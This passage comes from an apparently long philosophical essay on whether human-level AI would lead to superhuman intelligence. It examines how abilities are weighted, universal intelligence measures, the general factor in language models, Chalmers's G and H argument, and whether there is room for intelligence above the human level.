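In the opening example, the machine averages 92.5 on its two strong abilities. If those two share their weight equally, the machine beats the human as long as the third ability carries less than 52 per cent of the total. Testers can push the third ability past that limit without choosing any weights. If they divide it into three separate tests, the machine scores 30 on each, and all five tests count equally, the machine's average falls to 55, the same as with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The result of equal weighting therefore depends on how finely testers divide the abilities.

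Testers can also use an average that penalises weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates an existing AGI score with a family of averages that differ in how much weak abilities pull down the total. Applied to the example, some common members of that family give:

| Rule | Machine | Human | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 71.7 | 60 | Machine |
| Geometric mean | 63.5 | 60 | Machine |
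| Harmonic mean | 54.6 | 60 | Human |
| Lowest score | 30 | 60 | Human |

The right rule depends on the work. If a customer can use the machine for what it does well and hire a person for the rest, the arithmetic mean may be reasonable. If one weak ability ruins the job, the lowest score is a better guide.

Another option is to keep the scores separate. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) proposes that a superhuman game-playing system must beat a human player at some game and never be outperformed at any. It also requires that experts not judge the system's strategy below average in any game. By this rule the example machine isn't superhuman, and the human isn't ahead of it either. A machine that scored 61, 60 and 60 would pass the comparison of scores, although its advantage would be barely noticeable.

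*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* recalculates a score that Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult. Their test uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental abilities correlate in people. It scores ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each contributes at most 10 per cent, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

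By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, so the geometric mean of its ten scores is zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. That comparison supports using something like the lowest score as the overall measure, yet they add the ten scores together. They concede that the total could mislead, because a system that scored 90 per cent but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They also say that other weights could be reasonable, and recommend publishing the separate scores alongside the total.

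Their definition is of human-level AI, and it doesn't measure how far a machine has gone beyond that. A system that proves important new theorems gets the same 10 per cent for mathematics as one that has only mastered the tested material. Removing the cap would allow superhuman scores, but a very high score in mathematics could then offset a lack of memory in the total score.

### Time, computing power and tools

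Legg and Hutter describe two agents playing the same game. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points a turn. The other experiments for 80 turns, averaging 0.2 points, and then earns 1 point every turn. After 100 turns, the quick agent leads by about 90 points to 36. They are tied at turn 640, and after 1,000 turns the experimenter leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better therefore depends on when the game stops. Legg and Hutter address this by capping the total reward in each environment, so that the environment's schedule of rewards determines how much early success counts.

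The same problem affects comparisons with institutions. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, discusses how the retailer Target prevents theft. A guard at the door can respond as fast as a person protecting their own chewing gum, but the organisation does no new thinking at that moment. Target was probably much smarter than an individual when it designed the procedures and incentives, which may have taken months or years.

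Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better. An emulated person running a thousand times faster than a human brain would do ten years of thinking in less than four days. Bostrom could count this as superintelligence, but Chalmers could not, because he excludes gains in speed.

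The extension step is much easier to defend if speed and collectives count as superintelligence. Once people can run one human-level AI, faster computers would give them a faster one, and more computers would give them a larger group, though the group would also have to coordinate well. Neither requires anyone to discover how to build a better mind, so a sceptic who accepts Bostrom's first two forms has conceded much of the argument. Most of the dispute about ladders was about quality superintelligence, which requires a new kind of improvement.

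In the 2012 survey chapter that Muehlhauser wrote with Anna Salamon, they charge systems for what they use. Following Yudkowsky, they define intelligence as:

intelligence = optimisation power ÷ resources used.

Optimisation power is an agent's ability to bring about the outcomes it prefers, across many domains. Yudkowsky has proposed measuring it in bits. If only one in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good, by the agent's preferences, as the one it achieves, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power. Suppose two agents have equal optimisation power, but one needs far more computing time and other resources. The one that needs less is arguably more intelligent.

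Under the formula, a system can't score higher merely by using more resources, but the formula doesn't specify what counts as a resource (money, energy, time or computation) or how to combine them. It can also give a less capable system a higher score. A system that uses a tenth of a person's resources to achieve half as much has five times the person's ratio, even if it can't do the person's job.

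Falling prices can change the result too. Suppose a machine solves 90 problems for $900 and a person solves 60 for $60. The machine solves 0.1 problems per dollar and the person solves 1. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that, if current trends continue, the cost of running a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold each year. After two years, the machine would solve the same 90 problems for about $56, or 1.6 problems per dollar. If resources are measured in money, it would have overtaken the person through lower prices alone.

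Tools are another kind of resource. Hendrycks and colleagues treat web search as a workaround when a model uses it to cover for unreliable memory, but looking things up is a normal part of a human researcher's job. Letting both the machine and the human search compares them as researchers, while barring both from searching is closer to comparing their memories. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) fixes resources in advance and records a system's worst result in each family of tests, so that a developer can't choose the most flattering conditions afterwards.

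### How large a lead

Chalmers counts any lead over humans as superhuman intelligence, but for superintelligence he requires a lead as large as a human's over a mouse. Bostrom requires a superintelligence to exceed humans "greatly". Morris and colleagues rank systems by the percentage of people they outperform, so all these cases fall into one level, at 100 per cent. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces their table with the label "Artificial Superintelligence" for a general system at that level. A machine that narrowly beats the best person at every task therefore gets the same label as one that meets Chalmers's standard for superintelligence.

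*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) gives a numerical rule. The machine competes with groups of experts under the same constraints and price caps, and its lead in each family of tasks has to be statistically significant. In simplified notation:

*z* = *d* ÷ (*s* ÷ √*n*).

Here *d* is the machine's average lead, *s* is how much the lead varies from task to task (its standard deviation), and *n* is the number of tasks. Typically, *z* must be at least 2.

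Testers who apply this rule can be confident that a lead is real, but the lead might still be very small. Suppose the machine leads by half a point on average and *s* is 10. With 100 tasks, *z* is 0.5 and the machine fails. With the same lead over 10,000 tasks, *z* is 5 and it passes. The rule is enough for the extension step, where any margin counts, but deciding whether a machine is far beyond people also requires a minimum value of *d*.

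### Ranking and measuring

Measuring how far a machine is ahead of people requires a scale on which the size of a difference is meaningful, and IQ is not such a scale. Early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern tests instead place a person within a population whose average is 100, often with a standard deviation of 15. On that scale, about one person in 76 billion would score 200 or more, if the bell curve held that far out, but we couldn't conclude from the score that this person was twice as intelligent as an average person. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure because machines might differ by many orders of magnitude and the population of machines keeps changing.

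Chalmers raises a more general difficulty. He writes that if the argument for an intelligence explosion works on one measure, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. Suppose the most intelligent human scores 100 and each generation of machines scores 10 per cent more than the last. The gains are 10 points, then 11, then 12.1, and the 49th generation passes 10,000, a hundred times the human score. If the same machines are scored by the base-10 logarithms of these numbers, the human scores 2, each generation adds a constant amount of about 0.04, and the 49th generation scores just over 4, about twice the human score. Taking logarithms a second time makes each gain smaller than the one before, as if returns were diminishing.

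Chalmers replies by restricting the argument to measures that match people's intuitions well enough for a very high score to mean intelligence far beyond ours. He also suggests treating each generation's gain as a ratio and defining superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred. That makes the reasoning valid, because if each generation is 1.1 times as intelligent as the last, the total eventually passes a hundred times the human level. But someone still has to explain what a hundred times human intelligence would be like, and why it corresponds to the gap between a human and a mouse. Intuition is a weak guide to this because nobody has encountered such a system.

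This objection is less of a problem for the extension step. Taking logarithms changes the distances between scores but not their order, so a machine that scored higher than the most intelligent human still does. Anyone who argues only that machines will surpass people can therefore ignore the objection, provided a single ranking already exists, but anyone who argues that each gain will be proportionate to the last has to defend a particular scale.

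The proviso matters when a score combines several abilities, because testers can change the ranking by rescaling the abilities before averaging them. To get the harmonic mean in the table above, they average the reciprocals of the scores and then take the reciprocal of that average. The example machine falls behind on that scale.

A definition could avoid the problem by using units that already have a meaning, such as hours of work. Genewein and colleagues' standard suggests this approach, since people can count experts and years. But a machine that replaces twice as many experts may not be able to solve problems twice as hard.

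### Behaviour and inner workings

Chalmers counts only behaviour, and Legg and Hutter place no restriction on how an agent works inside. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists the same idea among the principles of Morris and colleagues, who care about what an AGI can do, not how it does it. One advantage is that nobody has to settle what understanding is before testing a machine. It also means that a machine can't be denied credit because its methods seem unimpressive, as chess programs were for a while because they searched millions of positions.

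The drawback is that testers can observe only a small sample of behaviour. A model that has memorised the answers may score the same as one that can work them out, but perform very differently on the next problem. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend rephrasing questions or substituting similar ones, in case developers have trained the model on the test. They also try to test separate underlying abilities, to avoid giving credit for workarounds. For example, developers often give a model a very long text to read in place of a lasting memory, which works until a project needs weeks of accumulated experience. These are still tests of behaviour, but testers choose them for what they reveal about the model's internal workings.

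A definition also has to specify who directs the machine's behaviour. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises Hendrycks and colleagues for being specific about the human comparison, but objects that they don't say whether it is enough for a machine to perform when prompted. A machine may answer any question better than any person but never work out which question to ask. Someone who wants an adviser could call it superhuman, while someone who wants an independent scientist would not.

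### Definitions that build in the answer

Some definitions make the step beyond human level nearly automatic. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that people have only a subset of the abilities of a true AGI, which could match all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence. It concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, and that a sudden takeoff follows "from definitions". That conclusion is fair if AGI requires abilities people lack. But a human-level machine then isn't yet an AGI, and how long it would take to become one is still an open question.

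*The Geometry of Benchmarks* requires an AGI to show sustained self-improvement without human help. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* requires a superintelligence to keep improving itself as well as outperform experts. These categories may be useful for regulators, but anyone who adopts them makes "AGI will improve itself" true by definition, so it can't count as a discovery. They also couldn't call a machine AGI or superintelligent if it outperformed every living scientist but could not improve itself.

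The answer can also depend on how human-level intelligence is defined. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves "full" AGI for a system that autonomously does roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or better. Such a machine would arguably surpass every individual, since nobody is an expert at everything. Chalmers's extension step starts much lower, from a machine that matches an average person. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a machine while one says that AGI leads immediately to superhuman intelligence and the other says that human-level AI may take decades to reach it.

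## Whether such a definition exists

Someone could make all seven of those choices and still not measure anything in particular. A tester could average scores for a person's shoe size, singing voice and knowledge of Latin, but nobody would learn much from the resulting number. Some critics think an intelligence score is like that, at least if it has to cover machines as well as people. If they are right, "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" has no definite meaning, so there is no fact about whether human-level AI leads to it.

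### A score for every agent

The best evidence that a general definition can exist is that Legg and Hutter wrote one down. Their measure, universal intelligence, gives every agent a score between 0 and 1, so in principle it can compare any two agents, whether human, animal or machine. Even *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which criticises the measure, credits it with showing that intelligence can, in principle, be formalised.

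The weak point is the reference computer, which sets the weight of each environment. Legg and Hutter expected the choice to matter little among reasonable machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without some restriction it can matter almost completely. (Marcus Hutter is an author of both papers.)

One of their constructions starts with AIXI, the ideal agent that gets the highest possible score on the original reference computer. It uses an environment in which AIXI's first action brings a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action brings a reward of 1 forever. A short program can describe this environment, so the measure already includes it. On a different reference computer, the environment can be so simple that it gets 99.9 per cent of the total weight. AIXI's score then falls to 0.001 at most, and any agent that starts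 with a different action scores at least 0.999.

The choice of reference computer can also raise an agent's score. For any agent that a computer could run, there is a reference computer that puts its score as close to the maximum as anyone likes. This includes an agent that does nothing, which would then rank as almost the most intelligent agent possible.

Leike and Hutter agree that their computers are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of the natural computer that a defender would use instead. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to define one by how easily computers simulate each other, and found that the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. Another idea is to accept only computers that can imitate some agreed computer with a short program. But one of Leike and Hutter's rigged computers needs only about 10 extra bits for this, and an AIXI built on it will obey an arbitrary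 rule as long as the expected reward for obeying is more than about a thousandth of the maximum. Requiring a short program in both directions would exclude more of these cases, but someone would still have to choose the agreed computer.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* adds that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Some bias of this kind is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments and their weights have to add up to a finite total. Under any weighting, a finite number of environments account for nearly all of that total, and the tester can only choose which ones.

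So infinitely many general definitions exist, and they differ on which agents are intelligent. People could pick one reference computer by convention, as they once picked a length for the metre. But a different reference computer may reverse the ranking of two agents, whereas a different unit of length never changes which of two sticks is longer.

### One dimension or many

In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly argues that no convention would help, because intelligence has many dimensions and "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept. He points out that nobody can rank parrots, squirrels, octopuses and gorillas by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is unintelligent in other ways. Kelly expects AI systems to have a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses, and suggests thinking of them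 as "artificial aliens".

He also predicts that AI systems will exceed people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He reasons that engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised machine. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a class beat any individual's physical achievements, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

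Kelly's prediction doesn't fit well with the claim that the concept is meaningless. If one entity did everything people do, and did it better, "smarter than humans" would be a fair description of it. Kelly understands the idea well enough to predict that it won't happen. His animal examples show only the weaker claim that there is often no answer to which of two minds is smarter.

The argument from trade-offs also has a gap, because trade-offs limit what designers can do with given resources, and those resources grow. A laptop from 2026 is faster and lighter than one from 1996 and has more memory, though the designers of both had to trade speed against weight. A machine also doesn't have to fit in a skull or run on about 20 watts, as a human brain does. Specialised machines may well beat a general machine of the same size, but the general machine might still beat people.

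The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make a more careful case in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, but they deny that anyone can combine all the goals and environments into one number without being arbitrary. Suppose a researcher sorts every task into types, weights the types and calculates that a system's intelligence is 3.56. According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, another model that is about as plausible will always give a very different result. They don't think human abilities provide a neutral standard either. People can't detect electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and judging other systems by human abilities is as unfair as judging people by a dolphin's standard of echolocation.

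Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman ability with mistakes that few people would make. For example, researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways no person would notice. Some critics conclude that the classifier understands nothing. They reply that optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. One bizarre failure or a high IQ score is therefore only weak evidence about a system's general ability.

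Strange intelligence also makes it harder to say when the extension step begins. Schneider, whose idea of savant systems Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, argues that chatbots already surpass people in so many ways that developers would have to make them worse at some things to get a machine that matched a normal human. Anyone who expects machines to act just like us before they become superintelligent might therefore be caught off guard. Chalmers's version of the argument doesn't require such a machine, since human-level AI only has to be *at least* as capable as an average person. But it does require a way to weigh strengths against weaknesses, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel say we don't have one. They also point out that an exponential curve needs a quantity on its vertical axis, and intelligence can't be that quantity without an ordering of minds.

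Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, objects to the idea of *general* intelligence. He co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which questions whether humans are truly general. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, he and his colleagues argue that evolution made people highly specialised and that we can't see our own blind spots. They say that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. In a February 2026 speech covered by Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, LeCun similarly said that people feel general because they can only imagine problems they could understand.

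The paper also cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no method can be best at every possible problem. For example, every method of predicting the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s is right exactly half the time, averaged over all possible sequences. This is because for each sequence where a guess is right, there is another that differs only in that digit, where the same guess is wrong.

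Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called LeCun "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports. He says that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are extremely general. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that a brain can handle only an "infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems. That is true, but nearly all possible sequences of digits are noise that nobody wants to predict. The theorem rules out a mind that is best at everything conceivable, but Hassabis wasn't claiming that people have one.

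LeCun's objection does little to weaken the idea of superhuman intelligence, which is judged by human standards. The paper itself proposes a superhuman goal, an intelligence that "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do". LeCun rejects the name most people give to human-level AI, but a commenter in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a LessWrong forum discussion, quotes him as accepting that machines will eventually surpass people "in all domains where humans are intelligent".

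### The general factor

In people, there is some evidence for a single dimension. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. To calculate it, psychologists can look for the weighted combination of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If there are *n* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, this combination captures a share of the variation equal to

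(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *n*.

With ten unrelated tests, the largest single factor accounts for 10 per cent of the variation in scores. If each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.4, it accounts for 46 per cent. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) gives the usual range for people as 40 to 60 per cent. He also notes that separately designed sets of tests yield almost the same general factor, *g*, that *g* predicts success at school and work, and that researchers have found evidence for it in mice.

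The critics of *g* mostly accept these correlations but dispute their cause. As Chalmers mentions, the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that *g* is a statistical artefact. An old model by the psychologist Godfrey Thomson shows how this could happen. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will then share about 25 abilities, which gives them a correlation of about 0.5. With ten such tests, the formula above gives a general factor of 55 per cent, well within the human range, even though the model contains no general ability. A rival explanation is that abilities help each other develop, so that a child who reads well also learns more mathematics.

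If Thomson is right, *g* can still be a useful summary of how people differ, but applying it to a machine is problematic. A teacher may be able to infer something about schoolchildren's reading from their arithmetic scores, but no one can infer from a calculator's arithmetic whether it can read. Chalmers accepts that correlations between human abilities may not hold in artificial systems, and researchers can check whether they do.

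Several groups have treated each language model as a test-taker and found a large general factor across models. Ilić and Gignac's 2024 study found a factor that accounts for 65.6 per cent of the variation, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten tests. Krakauer found 90 per cent for 19 models on five tests covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

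Part of this is that newer models are better than older ones at everything. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the factor still accounted for 77 per cent. But developers also train models on much of the same text and design them in similar ways, so we should expect their abilities to rise together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes the size of its factor partly to a fault in the tests, many of which measure the same thing. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found one general factor, along with smaller patterns that the factor didn't explain. For example, models that did well on a test of common sense tended to do slightly worse, relative to their general level, on a test of avoiding popular falsehoods.

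Krakauer's title refers to his finding that the factor has weakened. On four of the tests, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent among the next seven, and 64 per cent among four released from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that models built for reasoning had begun to specialise. He acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish this, and when he pooled models from all periods, the factor still accounted for 93 per cent. Models had also come close to full marks on some tests, which leaves little variation to analyse.

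As another sign of specialisation, he reports that after he removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between the five tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. But this is mostly a mathematical consequence of removing the factor. The factor weights the five tests almost equally, so what remains of each model's scores has to add up to about zero. Five quantities that add up to zero and vary by similar amounts have an average correlation of −0.25, whether or not there is any specialisation. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

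A common factor in AI models' test scores makes it easier to say that one language model is more capable than another. It doesn't put people and models on the same scale, because the combination of tests that best separates models from each other may be a poor way to compare a model with a person.

### Measures made by people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so a machine that far surpassed humans on it would matter enormously. He added that the argument might also work with a less human-centred measure.

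The first reply seems enough for the extension step, which is about surpassing people. If a machine outdoes every scientist at science, it doesn't matter much that another species would have designed a different test. The distortion could still matter in practice, because testers who look only for human skills may miss an important ability in a machine that no human has. This is close to Schneider's worry about being caught off guard.

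Massimo Pigliucci, another philosopher, made a more basic complaint after hearing Chalmers give a talk on the singularity in New York. He wrote for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, and argued that without definitions a philosopher had nothing to analyse. He also thought that the condition "absent defeaters" reduced the argument to the claim that something is true unless something proves it false.

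Chalmers's published paper partly answers this by defining all three terms and limiting what counts as a defeater. But the definitions only rank one system as more intelligent than another, or far more, so they are no clearer than the word "intelligent". Pigliucci is right that the argument needs support here.

He goes too far in suggesting that nothing can be said until someone supplies a definition. People compared temperatures for centuries before physicists could say what temperature was. Early thermometers filled with different liquids gave different values for the gap between two temperatures, but people could usually agree on which of two baths was hotter. If intelligence is like that, we could know that a machine had passed us without knowing by how much. Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel would answer that temperature turned out to have a single scale, and that nobody has shown the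 same for intelligence.

### Replacing intelligence with G and H

Chalmers has a version of the argument that avoids measuring intelligence at all. It uses two specific capacities, which he calls G and H. (His G has nothing to do with Spearman's *g*.) G is a capacity that helps a system create systems with more of the same capacity, and his example is programming ability. H is something people care about for other reasons, such as a particular kind of reasoning. Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

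1. People can create systems with more G than people have.
2. From then on, when one system has more G than another, the systems it can create have at least proportionately more G as well.
3. A system with enough G will have as much H as anyone cares to name.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, both G and H will rise far above the human level.

Suppose people have a programming ability of 100 and the best system they can create has 120. That system has 1.2 times as much G as people, so by premise 2 the best system it can create has at least 1.2 times as much G as the best that people can create, or at least 144. The next has at least 172.8. By the 26th generation, G is more than a hundred times the human level.

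Premise 3 allows H to grow much more slowly. If H is the base-10 logarithm of G, people start with an H of 2. The first 26 generations raise it to about 4 and the next 25 to about 6, and it eventually reaches any level. Premise 3 does rule out a capacity with a ceiling. If H = 10 − 100 ÷ G, for example, people have an H of 9 and every generation has a higher H than the last, but no system ever reaches 10. Someone could watch G and H rise together for a long time without being able to tell which case they were in.

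With this version, nobody has to rank an octopus against a gorilla or decide how much vision counts compared with mathematics. Programming ability is also fairly specific, which answers some of Pigliucci's complaint. He heard a version of this at the talk and objected that G was "unspecified".

Some difficulties remain. Programming combines several skills, such as finding errors and planning large systems, so testers still have to decide how much weight to give each, though they are likely to disagree less. Premise 2 is about proportions, so it still requires a scale on which ratios are meaningful, as the original argument did. The extension step needs only something like premise 1, which depends on order alone.

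But premise 1 gives us only a superhuman programmer. Whether that programmer is also better than people at science, persuasion or keeping the peace depends on how these abilities are correlated, which Chalmers calls a substantive open question. He thinks programming ability is more plausibly linked to scientific ability than to happiness. He also thinks there will probably be enough links to make the result interesting, though he gives no evidence about how strong they are.

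He makes the requirement easier to meet in two ways. The link only has to hold in some type of system that people can build, not in every possible system. And it is enough for systems with more G to be better at *creating* systems with H, even if they lack H themselves. For example, a brilliant designer might build a happy machine while being miserable, or a machine that is good at chemistry while knowing none.

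Studies of language models offer some evidence about the direct link, but it is hard to interpret. On Krakauer's set of five tests, models that did well on the programming test also did well on the other four. Yet he found almost no correlation (0.04) between the programming test and a harder test of general knowledge outside the set. That figure may rest on as few as five models, the minimum he required for each pair of tests.

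Even in a larger sample, scores could rise together without any ability helping another, because developers usually try to improve many abilities at once. A better test would be to train a model further on programming alone and see which other scores improved. Testing the indirect link would require a different experiment, in which systems with different levels of programming ability each try to build a system that is good at chemistry.

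### Better at everything

Much of the dispute about definitions disappears if a machine does better than every person at every task on a list. However anyone weights the tasks, the machine is ahead. Let *mᵢ* be its score on task *i*, *hᵢ* the score of any person, and *wᵢ* the weight of the task, where no weight is negative and at least one is positive. The machine's lead is

*w*₁(*m*₁ − *h*₁) + *w*₂(*m*₂ − *h*₂) + … + *wₙ*(*mₙ* − *hₙ*).

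The machine scores higher on every task, which is usually called dominance. Its total, geometric mean, harmonic mean and lowest score are therefore higher too. Testers can't change this by rescaling the scores, as long as a better performance still gets a higher score.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that another plausible model could assign such a machine a very different number, but no sensible model would rank it below us. So, at least in this case, their disagreement with people who expect superhuman intelligence is about what machines will be able to do. They think savant systems are much more likely than a machine that beats us at virtually everything, because people will probably keep some advantages as long as their minds work differently from machines. Kelly predicts the same because of trade-offs. LeCun, if the LessWrong commenter quotes him correctly, expects machines to beat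 us in every area.

A machine can fall short of dominance and still be ahead under most weightings. In the earlier example of three specialists and an all-rounder, the machine easily beats the all-rounder, but on each ability it scores 80 and one of the specialists scores 90. Each specialist scores only 50 on the other two abilities. If a specialist's best ability has weight *w* and the weights add up to 1, the specialist's total is 50 + 40*w*, which exceeds the machine's 80 only when *w* is above 0.75. So the machine is more intelligent than any of the four unless a single ability gets more than three-quarters of the total weight, and few people would defend that as a measure of *general* intelligence.

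Suppose a machine leads a person by an average of *L* points on the tasks where it is stronger and trails by an average of *D* points on the others. It falls behind overall only if the tasks where it is weaker carry more than *L* ÷ (*L* + *D*) of the total weight. With a lead of 40 points and a deficit of 10, the threshold is 80 per cent. With a lead of 10 and a deficit of 40, it is 20 per cent, and reasonable people could easily disagree about whether the weaker tasks should carry more weight than that.

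Full dominance is a very demanding standard when the list of tasks is long. If a machine had a 99.9 per cent chance of beating the best person at each of 1,000 tasks, and the chances were independent, it would have only about a 37 per cent chance of winning at all 1,000. Some tasks also make winning impossible. No machine can beat a competent person at noughts and crosses, because a competent player can always force a draw. A workable standard would therefore allow ties, requiring the machine to do at least as well as the best person on every task and better on some.

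The list also has to leave some things out. Leike and Hutter proved that if it includes every environment a computer could simulate, no agent dominates any other. If two agents act differently in some situation and one goes on to do better, there is always an environment that leads to the same situation, then rewards the worse agent forever, whatever it does, and gives the better agent nothing. Even AIXI doesn't dominate an agent that does nothing, because some environments reward doing nothing. Similarly, an examiner could always add a question whose correct answer is whatever the weaker candidate wrote. Nobody would accept that question in a real exam, but a mathematical definition that covers every possible task has to include it. Dominance is possible only on a chosen list, and for comparing machines with people, the obvious choice is the work that people want done.

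## Whether there is room above the human level

A machine can beat every person at a task only if the best people leave room for improvement. The best noughts and crosses players already play perfectly, so no machine can do better. Chess had so much room above the best human play that no grandmaster can now expect to beat a program running on a phone. The extension step assumes that intellectual work in general is more like chess than noughts and crosses.

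### Reasons to expect room

Even McDermott, who doubts the amplification step, gives a good reason to think that human intelligence is below the maximum. Chalmers cites McDermott's remark that it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence needed for civilisation were also the highest level possible. People began farming and writing within roughly the last 12,000 years, too short a time for their brains to have changed much. They probably started soon after they became able to, in evolutionary terms, so people today are probably still close to the lowest level needed.

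Chalmers adds that the space of possible programs is vast and that evolution is unlikely to have come close to exhausting it. Natural selection also favours intelligence only when it leads to more descendants, and a bigger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous.

Brains also have physical limits that machines don't share. According to *plenty of room above us*, human nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less, and a machine can send them about four million times faster. Neurons are so slow that a brain can't quickly do a calculation with more than about a hundred steps in a row. Brain size is also limited, because a baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal, while people could build a computer the size of a city.

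Chalmers doesn't count speed alone as intelligence, which rules out some of these advantages. Size still counts, but the evidence about it is mixed. In his interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel mentions a correlation of about 0.3 between skull size and IQ, which would account for only about 9 per cent of the variation in IQ between people. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as we do, so extra neurons aren't enough without the right organisation.

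The ability to copy machines may matter more. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told economists and bankers in an October 2026 lecture, published as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, that there was only one of him and that he had taken almost 40 years to build up the experience to give the speech. Once developers have trained a machine to give such a speech, they can run as many copies as their computers allow. By Chalmers's definition, though, a thousand copies of a human-level machine are still human-level.

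Legg and Hutter's intelligence scale has a maximum, because no agent can score higher than AIXI. Hutter's commentary on Chalmers, *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), leaves open where people fall on that scale. If we are near the bottom, machines could rise so far above us that their rise would look like an explosion to outsiders, despite the maximum. If we are near the top, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than us, but we could still understand them.

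Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, thinks human intelligence may be fairly near the maximum. He treats every mind as an approximation to an ideal, such as always choosing the best action given what one knows and wants, and doubts there is room above people for more than a few rounds of improvement. If people reach 80 per cent of the ideal and each generation of machines is 10 per cent better than the last, the first generation reaches 88 per cent, the second reaches 96.8 per cent, and a third would pass the maximum. If people reach only 1 per cent of the ideal, there is room for 48 generations. Rosenbloom doesn't estimate where people are. Even in the first case, one generation is enough for superhuman intelligence, so his doubt is about the amplification step.

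Intelligence might also have limits that nobody has discovered yet. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) compares them with Dunbar's number, an estimate from primate brain and group sizes that a person can maintain at most 100 to 250 stable relationships. The paper concedes that there is no reason to place a limit on intelligence near the human level, but argues that there is little reason to place it far above us either. A limit on intelligence itself can't be below the level of the most intelligent person, so it would block the extension step only if it were exactly at that level, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

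### The range of human ability

Some people expect machines to cross the human range almost at once because they think it is narrow. *Plenty of room above us* argues that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between the idiot and a mouse.

Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts reply that clever people may only be better instances of the same design, compares people to rocket cars. A mechanic can fix a rocket car with a broken fuel tank in an afternoon because someone has already designed a fast car. An inventor whose first car has just reached two miles an hour may be two centuries away from building one as fast. Grace also points out that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living person's. AI surpassed the abilities of a dead person years ago, but that did not indicate that it would soon surpass those of a living one.

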